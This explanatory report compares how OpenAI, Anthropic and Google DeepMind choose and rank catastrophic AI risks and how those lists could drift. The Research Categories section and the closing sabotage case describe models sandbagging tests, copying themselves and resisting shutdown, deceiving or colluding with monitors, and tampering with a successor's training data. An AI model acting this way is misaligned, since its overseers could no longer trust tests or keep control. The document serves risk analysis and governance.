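# How frontier AI developers build and prioritise lists of catastrophic risks, and what keeps those lists from drifting toward minor concerns

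## What a catastrophic-risk list is, and what it means for one to drift

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of them keep a catastrophic-risk list, which names the catastrophes that their models might cause or help someone cause, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack, or AI research that runs too fast for people to supervise. The list typically has two to five entries, and the company publishes it as part of a longer policy on severe risks.

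The list matters because much of the company's work depends on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes what happens once OpenAI makes a danger a "Tracked Category". Staff write an account of how the harm could come about, which an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. From that account, staff identify the model abilities that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. They test each major new model for those abilities before release and report the results to the panel. If a model reaches "High", the lower of two levels, OpenAI undertakes not to release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If it reaches "Critical", the upper level, the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

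These duties can become expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the rules in the 2025 text may soon change.

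A danger not on the list usually triggers none of this. OpenAI does keep a middle tier of "Research Categories", for which its staff develop risk accounts and tests but set no High or Critical levels. It also handles many lesser harms through usage rules and product safeguards. But nobody has a standing duty to test for an unlisted catastrophe before release.

### The basic terms in one example

If a chatbot can coach a beginner through laboratory biology, safety engineers would call that ability a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. The *risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, takes this standard definition from older industries. For the chatbot, the risk combines the chance that somebody uses it to start an outbreak with the number of people who would die.

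Judging that chance requires a *risk model*, a written account of who does what, in which order, and with what result. Examining the chatbot alone is not enough. In this case, a small group with basic training wants to kill people. It uses the chatbot's advice to get past failures that would otherwise have stopped it, then produces and releases a known pathogen, killing thousands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a proper risk model needs both the causal scenario and an estimate of how likely and how harmful it is. The paper reserves the term "threat model" for scenarios with a deliberate adversary, though developers use it more loosely.

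A *severity floor* is the smallest harm that qualifies for the list. OpenAI sets its floor at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outbreak meets that floor, but the same chatbot helping one man poison his neighbour does not. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a listed risk calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Developers call this extra help *uplift*. The *safety framework* is the published policy that sets out the list, the floor and the thresholds.

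People often mistake evidence about a hazard for an estimate of risk. A high score on a biology test is evidence about the hazard, and Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates stop there. The score is one input to a risk model, but it is not enough to predict how many attacks to expect, because it does not measure who wants to attack or what other obstacles they would face.

### Where the lists came from

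The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, traces the practice to September 2023, when Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A few days later ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, explained the general idea in a blog post and disclosed that it had helped Anthropic with the policy.

OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its own framework, which listed four dangers: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and copy itself without much human help. The company wanted a short list so that its testers could "go deep" in each area. It described the four as a minimal set of "tripwires" and said that any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision would have to cross at least one of them.

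A practice of two companies then became a commitment by many. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories had to explain how they chose their thresholds, but the commitments did not include a common list of catastrophes.

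The companies used that freedom to write different lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks and finds three recurring entries: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, started with only biological and cyber threats.

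### Three kinds of drift

A catastrophic-risk list drifts when the list, or the attention behind it, moves toward less severe harms. This can happen in three ways.

*Dilution* means that a developer adds lesser risks to a list of grave ones. According to METR's survey, NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside chemical and nuclear weapons. Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, lists child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Neither list is a demonstrated case of dilution, because dilution happens over time and the survey mostly describes the lists at one point. Dilution is a worry because labour is scarce, and a team that can test for four risks thoroughly will test for eight less well.

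*Displacement* happens when staff and testing shift to lesser harms while the published list stays the same. Outsiders can hardly see this happen, and two episodes at OpenAI show how difficult it is to interpret the signs.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its framework. In the job listing, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, the company referred to "new risks of severe harm". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emphasised AI models' effects on mental health in his post announcing the job, and Rogelberg (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, described the role in terms of users' mental health and cybersecurity. Of these two concerns, only cybersecurity is on OpenAI's list. But a social media post doesn't show how OpenAI will staff its preparedness work, and Altman may have mentioned mental health simply because the public had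 been reading about it.

The second episode came in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said that the team still exists, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety. Those subjects match the three entries on OpenAI's list. Even if the newspaper was right, nothing in the account shows that anyone moved from catastrophic risks to smaller problems. Constantin was concerned that no single team had an overall view any more, which would make displacement harder to notice if it occurred.

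*Lowering* means reducing the severity floor. If OpenAI changed "thousands" of deaths to "dozens", every heading on its list could stay the same, but an attack that shut down one hospital group might now qualify under "Cybersecurity". Because such attacks are more common and easier to imitate in a test, they could come to fill the category. OpenAI defends its high floor on roughly these grounds, as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size.

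Adding a harm to the list corrects it if new evidence shows that the harm is graver than the company had believed. Moving testers onto a listed catastrophe that has become more imminent is also a correction. Calling a change drift requires a judgement about severity, which readers can seldom make from the framework's text alone.

### The opposite failure

A developer could keep its list from drifting and still leave out the catastrophe that actually happens. For critics, Meta's list is an example. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25% for coverage of known risks and noted the absence of nuclear and radiological threats, persuasion, loss of control and automated AI research. The score is based on the paper's own checklist, so it mostly measures how far Meta's list differs from that checklist. The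 more damaging finding is that Meta gave no justification for selecting these particular areas, which leaves critics very little reasoning to challenge.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has named and knows how to measure, and a new kind of danger may not have been named or be measurable yet. OpenAI had conceded part of this in 2023, when it called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

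Some catastrophes may also not be caused by any single company. The Federation of American Scientists compares them to climate change, where no single firm's emissions cause sea levels to rise. If AI causes harm through the combined effect of many systems, each developer can test its own model and correctly find nothing alarming. Choosing the list's entries more carefully wouldn't fix this, which is one reason the Federation wants public policy alongside the frameworks.

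A strict entry requirement keeps lesser harms off the list, but also grave harms whose risk models are still incomplete, while a loose requirement admits both.

### Who decides what is minor

The discussion so far assumes that harms can be ranked by size and that the largest should come first. Many people reject the second assumption. Harms such as fraud and non-consensual sexual images already have victims, and one can argue that a company owes those people more than it owes the hypothetical victims of an event that may never happen. On this view, a list confined to catastrophes has its priorities reversed, and drifting toward smaller harms would improve it.

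Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate a forecast against. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and disagree, arguing that the record of evidence is itself skewed, so a policymaker who waits for good data will systematically neglect some problems.

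But Casper and colleagues also point out that AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds and tend to overlook harms to other people, such as those related to caste or religion in India. A harm can therefore look minor to the people writing a list because it is remote from their own lives.

The Federation of American Scientists says developers can and should address present and future risks at the same time, under separate policies. That works as long as the two do not compete for the same people. When they do, developers have to choose, and a severity floor is not enough to guide that choice because it is based only on the size of a harm. A harm that falls below the floor can still deserve much of a company's effort.

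### Why the evidence may pull toward lesser harms

Records of past harm include frequent harms but not unprecedented ones. Suppose one harm kills a single person 10,000 times a year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten million people. Both have an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. After ten years, the first has produced 100,000 recorded cases, while the second has a 99% chance of having produced none. An analyst who worked only from the records would then treat the first as an enormous problem and overlook the second.

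Casper and colleagues give the real example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful launches before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. Those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a vehicle that failed on one launch in four would still get through nine in a row about 7.5% of the time.

A company that wants to list an unprecedented catastrophe has to argue for it by identifying a plausible actor, laying out the chain of steps, and showing with a test that a model can now supply a missing step. OpenAI acknowledges that some safeguards must guard against harms that "have never been realized". Listing fraud is easier to justify because there is evidence of past fraud. A company that lets its list follow the available data will therefore tend to move it toward lesser harms, even if nobody there decides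 that catastrophes matter less.

That is a hypothesis, and one reason to doubt its simple form is that data on present harms are often poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that incidents of scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but systematic figures on how common and severe they are are scarce. News coverage fills some of the gap, but *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that media attention varies a good deal between themes and over time. The vividness of a harm may therefore influence a list more than data does.

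Measurement can also favour one catastrophe over another. Touzet and colleagues observe that what analysts quantify in AI risk depends more on the available measurements than on which risks come first. A developer can readily give a model a biology exam or a hacking exercise, but nobody has an equally good test for a gradual loss of human control. Favouring the risks that are easier to measure would then make the list narrower but no less severe, which is the opposite failure to drifting toward minor concerns.

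Some changes have gone the other way. OpenAI took persuasion off its list in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. If the hypothesis is right, developers should tend to add lesser risks or reassign their testers after well-publicised incidents, and serious risks that lack a convenient test should be less likely to be added or kept. If lists instead stay the same or become stricter through a run of incidents, something other than the supply of data is keeping them from drifting.

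## The published rules for putting a risk on the list

The most direct way to keep small harms off a list of catastrophic risks is a written rule for what can be added. If staff must show that a harm could be enormous before they add it, a month of headlines about a lesser harm should not be enough to get it listed. How well the rule works depends on what it requires and how much it leaves to judgement.

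The table compares the rules in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026), and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
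| Severity floor | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number; the examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems | No number; "severe" harm for the upper tier, "significant" harm for the lower |
| Rule for entry | Five criteria, all of which a risk must meet | No fixed test; each Risk Report must state how staff chose the risks | A foreseeable path from a model's abilities to severe or significant harm |
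| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies that Google does not name |

Biological weapons and automated AI research appear on all three lists. Anthropic leaves out cyberattacks, and only Google includes manipulation. So companies with similar products and access to much the same research have reached different conclusions about what counts as a catastrophe.

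OpenAI is also the only developer to put a number on the minimum harm that qualifies a risk for its list. Without a number, outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer lowered its minimum. Google could start treating an attack that killed 200 people as "severe" without changing its framework, whereas OpenAI would have to edit the text of its own.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's staff start with a broad risk assessment, which draws on internal research and on advice from academics, specialists, industry bodies and the US government. If they conclude that a model capability creates a real risk of severe harm, they check that capability against five criteria, which Meta's framework partly inspired. A capability that meets all five can become a Tracked Category.

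A risk is *plausible* if staff can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm. None of the five criteria includes a probability, so staff don't have to say how likely the path is. This helps with unprecedented catastrophes, whose probability nobody can estimate with much confidence. But it also means that a path with a one-in-ten chance of disaster qualifies on the same terms as one with a one-in-a-million chance, so the criteria can't rank the risks that pass.

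To be *measurable*, a risk needs tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. Staff can build these tests or adopt someone else's. For biological weapons, specialists wrote evaluations as a proxy, since carrying out a real attack would be unethical. The evaluations cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work.

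The *severe* criterion applies OpenAI's floor, which the company set high to keep attention on the gravest risks. A whole risk area meets the criterion if at least one plausible scenario in it reaches the floor. Cybersecurity meets it because someone might break into military or industrial systems, but a tester assigned to cybersecurity could still spend most of the week on ordinary ransomware. OpenAI guards against this in one category, biological and chemical weapons. Since biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones, its staff prioritise biological tests and use the results as the indicator for both.

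A harm is *net new* if nobody could have caused it in the same way without frontier AI, using the tools of, say, 2021. "In the same way" covers the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost, so an old crime can qualify if AI enables a novice to commit it or makes it much cheaper.

The fixed date prevents a risk from dropping off the list because a model that poses it is already on the market. If OpenAI compared each new model with those already released, then once any company had released a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon, the next model of equal ability would add nothing new. The risk would drop off the list even though the danger now existed. The other two developers also avoid this problem. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023.

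Rivals can still affect the safeguards for a listed risk. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own requirements, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The risk would stay on the list with less protection, and the list's headings would not show the change.

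The last criterion is that the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that either people feel it as soon as it happens or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm can therefore qualify if nobody could undo it.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI self-improvement, which does not kill anyone directly. A model reaches the High level in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The danger comes later, if research speeds up so much that people can no longer identify new risks or keep control of the system. OpenAI called this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The route to mass harm is indirect and speculative, so the criteria evidently allow entries that rest more on argument than on evidence.

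### Research Categories

Some grave risks fail a criterion. OpenAI puts five of them in its Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources;
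- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or colluding with the models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Some of these need better risk models or tests before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the protections around a Tracked Category. OpenAI promises to work on risk models and tests for all five, share summaries of the findings where it can, and have the Safety Advisory Group consider whether the evidence calls for a change.

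A few duties already apply. Once a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, long-range autonomy becomes a reason to require a written account of the safeguards against a misaligned model. If staff suspect sandbagging, they must either draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper bound on it.

This arrangement lets OpenAI keep its main list short without treating every other risk as minor. Its weak point is that it has no deadline. OpenAI reviews each Research Category "periodically", so a grave risk could remain there for years because nobody had built an adequate test.

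### Three dangers checked against the criteria

The verdicts below are illustrative and are not OpenAI's own. They apply the five criteria to one danger that clearly belongs on the list and two that many people would like to add.

| Criterion | Biological-weapon help for novices | Mass persuasion | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, by proxy | Partly | Poorly, before release |
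| Severe | Yes | Disputed | Only if separate cases count together |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, in cost and scale | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

The weapons case clearly meets most of the rules. With a model's help, a novice who could not have made a pathogen in 2021 could make one and kill thousands of people, and that harm would be irreversible. The requirement that the risk be measurable is the least securely met, because a model's good answers to laboratory questions don't prove that a novice would succeed in the lab.

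Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, but for mass persuasion it is much harder to show that this measurement tracks large-scale deaths. Many people would have to make their own decisions before persuasion led to a massacre, and journalists, courts and political opponents could respond. The harm is net new in OpenAI's sense, because a model can hold millions of individual conversations more cheaply than any propaganda ministry could have in 2021. It would usually fail the last criterion, since a society can correct false beliefs over time, though a stolen election that led to war would be an exception. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, it also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

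Of the three, emotional dependence best shows that OpenAI's floor alone would not exclude a frequent harm that affects one person at a time. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of victims and does not require them to come from a single event. If 500 million people used a chatbot, and dependence on it led to death or grave injury for one in 100,000 of them, there would be 5,000 victims, which is above the floor.

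The last criterion would probably keep chatbot dependence off the list, because the cases would accumulate over months and the company could change the model after the first ones came to light. But this reasoning treats the 5,000 cases as one outcome that someone could interrupt. For each person who dies, the harm is as irremediable as a death in an epidemic. A company under public pressure to list chatbot dependence could therefore do so by reinterpreting this criterion, without changing its numerical threshold.

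### Anthropic's ordinary-language definition

Anthropic has no such checklist. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Read literally, this is a much higher bar than OpenAI's, because an event that killed 3,000 people would be a catastrophe by most people's standards but might not destabilise any global system.

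Anthropic also tries to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It handles legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. This is a sensible defence against dilution, because a legislature that sets a lower threshold does not change the main list. However, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's separate framework is weaker and contains no binding rules on internal use of its models.

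Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The threshold for novel weapons involves a stronger attacker, perhaps a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic comes close to giving a number for the harm by requiring that the weapon have the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

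A third threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned with models used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety. Because the threshold is defined by an increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, a model could cross it, and even carry out the sabotage, without anyone having died.

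Anthropic's remaining threshold is for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it tests only AI research, both because that is easier to assess than the others and because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Ease of measurement therefore influences what Anthropic tests, even though the company has no formal "measurable" criterion.

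Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and doesn't explain why. The policy's high bar may be the reason, since an attack costing $300 billion would meet OpenAI's floor but might not disrupt global systems. The omission is still striking because OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to analyse cyber risk, though Anthropic can do so in its other publications.

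Those other publications include Risk Reports, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria staff used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the four in the policy. OpenAI's staff must apply criteria fixed in advance, whereas Anthropic's can adopt new ones with each report if they disclose them. This makes it easier for Anthropic to add a risk to its list, but readers must compare successive reports to detect drift.

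The argument about misalignment in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, one of which is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic thus accepts, at least for misalignment, that it has to defend the completeness of its scenarios as well as its answers to each. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the reports' transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

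### Google DeepMind's two tiers

Google's staff first search widely for risks that its models could create, using internal taxonomies, in-house expertise and outside research. They pick out those that could become significant or severe. For each area, they trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete one of those paths. That set becomes a *Critical Capability Level*, the threshold for the upper tier. If an attacker could find most of a recipe online but would always fail at one stage, the level would describe only help with that stage.

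Google has no formal requirement that a risk be easy to measure. It lists harmful manipulation even though it calls research on the subject "nascent" and labels the threshold exploratory. Google also observes that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Much the same facts would count against persuasion under OpenAI's last criterion, but Google keeps manipulation on its list and uses them to decide how much to spend on protecting the model from theft. It concludes that very costly security is not justified.

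In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, *Tracked Capability Levels*, for "significant" risks that appear at lower levels of ability. (OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are its main list.) The tier has two entries so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, where a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

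The lower tier carries lighter duties. When a model reaches a level in either tier, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body must accept that risk before external release. For a Critical level, staff must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. They set an alert threshold in advance so they know when a model is approaching that level, and Google recommends a specific security standard for the model's files.

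The weapons entry fits the definition, but Google's lower tier could still dilute the list. It adds attacks that are less severe than those Google already covered, and the people who assess them could be working on worse ones. This probably takes little effort away from severe attacks, because the work overlaps. A model will often become capable of enabling a lesser attack before a severe one, so staff can find faults in their tests and safeguards while the stakes are lower. A separate tier also lets Google list lesser attacks without stretching the meaning of "severe".

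The stealth entry raises a different concern, because losing control of a powerful model is not a lesser harm. Google says misalignment risks may begin when models become capable of stealth, and expects them to become severe when models can greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Misalignment has no Critical level of its own, so a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at research would stay in the lower tier, with no safety case required. If Google is wrong about the link between the two abilities, a serious risk would have too little protection.

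The two Tracked levels seem more likely to protect the focus on Critical levels than to weaken it, because both are in areas that also have Critical levels. Figures on how staff divide their time would be better evidence, but the framework doesn't give any. A Tracked level in an area with no catastrophic risk, such as copyright infringement, would be a clearer sign that the list was drifting toward minor concerns. Google says it may add levels for other risks as its risk models develop.

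### When a grave risk fails the test

The "measurable" criterion can exclude serious risks, such as nuclear attack. OpenAI doesn't consider this a minor concern, but it keeps nuclear and radiological risks in a Research Category. One reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so its staff can't fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These barriers are a reason to think an attack is less likely, but the secrecy only makes the risk harder for OpenAI to assess.

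Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is hard to fit under a measurability rule. A risk is measurable when test results closely track the danger, and sandbagging breaks that link. The better a model is at it, the less its testers can show. A strict rule would therefore exclude sandbagging because it undermines testing, which is also what makes it dangerous.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence for leaving risks that nobody can test off the list. Its safeguards begin when a model crosses a threshold, so an untestable risk might never trigger them. Listing it would take up staff time without making anyone safer. The company is working on tests for these risks, and it already trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and checks that they do. If the research succeeds, OpenAI can add the risks to the list.

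Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can list a risk before it has a good way to measure it, though this has drawbacks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It did not rely on that judgement alone, because it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

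Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Progress has doubled if the company gets the 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

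In November 2026 Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended share prospectus in which the company says it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, its documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. A few days before the declaration, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already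 met the threshold.

So competent people looked at much of the same evidence and could not agree on when the threshold was met. OpenAI hopes its "measurable" criterion will avoid this problem. But a rule that excluded automated research until everyone agreed on a test might have kept it off the list until after it arrived. It is probably better to list such a risk based on the argument for it and to set the threshold cautiously, as Anthropic did when it counted expected as well as observed progress.

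The rule against slow harms excludes only those that are both gradual and repairable, so irreversible ones still qualify for the list. The phrase "feasible measures to remediate" is a problem because a remedy can be feasible long before anyone applies it. For example, refiners could have stopped adding lead to petrol at any point, yet removing leaded petrol from the world's filling stations took most of a century. A company that assumes society will repair a slow harm is making a political forecast, and its engineers have no special expertise in politics.

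The developers respond that harms left off the list still get attention. OpenAI bans the use of its products for political manipulation, investigates influence operations and studies how its models affect people's emotional well-being. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google to its wider responsibility practices. There is also good reason to have different rules for slow harms, because a company can watch a gradual problem develop and correct its product, but it can't learn from a pandemic in time to prevent it. Testing before release is most valuable where later correction is impossible. This argument works only if somebody at the company has a duty to watch for slow harms and the power to act.

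### Who approves an entry

All three developers leave the final decision to people inside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a designee decides. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the chief executive does not need the board's prior consent.

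At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy's text. The board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. A Risk Report, which includes criteria for choosing risks, normally needs only the two executives' approval. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

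Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the bodies or people responsible for them. This omission is more serious because Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Without a numerical threshold for "severe" or named decision-makers, outsiders can't tell who would have to be persuaded to add a lesser harm to the upper tier.

Anthropic must also show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and let staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Those employees could notice that a risk had disappeared between reports, or that the stated criteria had become looser, before any outsider had the evidence. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

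## Written risk models and the arguments over particular entries

Before anyone can approve an entry, someone has to write down how the catastrophe would happen. Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should include the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the existing barriers that might stop them, and the final harm. A developer also needs to identify the bottleneck, which is the step at which attackers fail today but would succeed with a model's help. It must also specify an observation that would show the risk model to be wrong, because otherwise the entry can stay on the list whatever happens.

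### A misuse case

The following case is invented, but it starts from an ability that OpenAI's framework describes.

The *source of the hazard* is a model that can run a whole cyber operation against reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI treats that ability as enough for the High level in cybersecurity. The *actor* is a criminal group of ten people who extort companies. They have money and patience, but only two of them can break into a well-defended network. The actor matters because a large state's intelligence service could already do this and would gain much less from the model.

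The *pathway* begins when the group finds a way round the model's refusals. It runs copies of the model against several hundred electricity companies at once, takes control of equipment at forty of them and demands a ransom. When some companies refuse to pay, the group carries out its threat, and a region loses power for three weeks in January.

The *bottleneck* is skilled labour. Two experts can work on a few targets at a time, whereas copies of a model can work on hundreds. OpenAI similarly warns that automation could remove the limits on the volume of attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But an analyst can easily pick the wrong bottleneck. The grid, for example, may be safe mainly because engineers can switch to manual control within hours, in which case more break-ins would cause more nuisance but no catastrophe.

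The *harm* is several thousand deaths, because heating, water pumps and hospital equipment fail. The same first steps could instead end with forty companies losing a week of billing records, which is far below OpenAI's severity floor. If the writer stops at "attackers gain access", readers can't tell which outcome the entry is about.

The *existing defences* include the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring of accounts, the electricity companies' security staff and manual control. A risk model should give the evidence that each of these works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failed defence in a different area, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters had been off for those conversations for eleven months, so any risk model that relied on them during that time overstated the protection.

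The last part is the *observation that would count against the risk model*. If criminal groups have such AI models for two years and still attack only a few targets at a time, a shortage of skill was probably not what held them back. A trial could provide this evidence sooner, if semi-skilled teams with the AI model did no better than teams without it. The writer should name these results in advance, because it is easy to explain away a quiet year by saying the attack is still to come.

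### A sabotage case

The longest worked example that a developer has published is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the dangerous actor is the AI model itself. The report covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, a risk named in Anthropic's policy. It excludes threats that depend on people deliberately doing harm.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes eight risk pathways. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research, or undermine particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code or tamper with training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

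In the case of tampering with training data, a capable model helps prepare the data for its successor, which learns from it to hide some aim from its overseers. Staff test the successor, see nothing wrong and give it wider access than the old model had. AI removes the bottleneck of access here. A human saboteur would have to get a job at the company, could work in only one or two teams and would risk prison. A model that the whole company uses is already at work in most teams, and people cannot read everything it produces.

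The harm is less definite than in the electricity case, because Anthropic's account ends with a higher chance of some later catastrophe. Anthropic has good reason to stop there, since a misaligned successor could do damage in many ways and the company would want to prevent the sabotage whichever one followed. But the entry's severity then depends on a final step that nobody has written out, and a sceptic can fairly ask for it.

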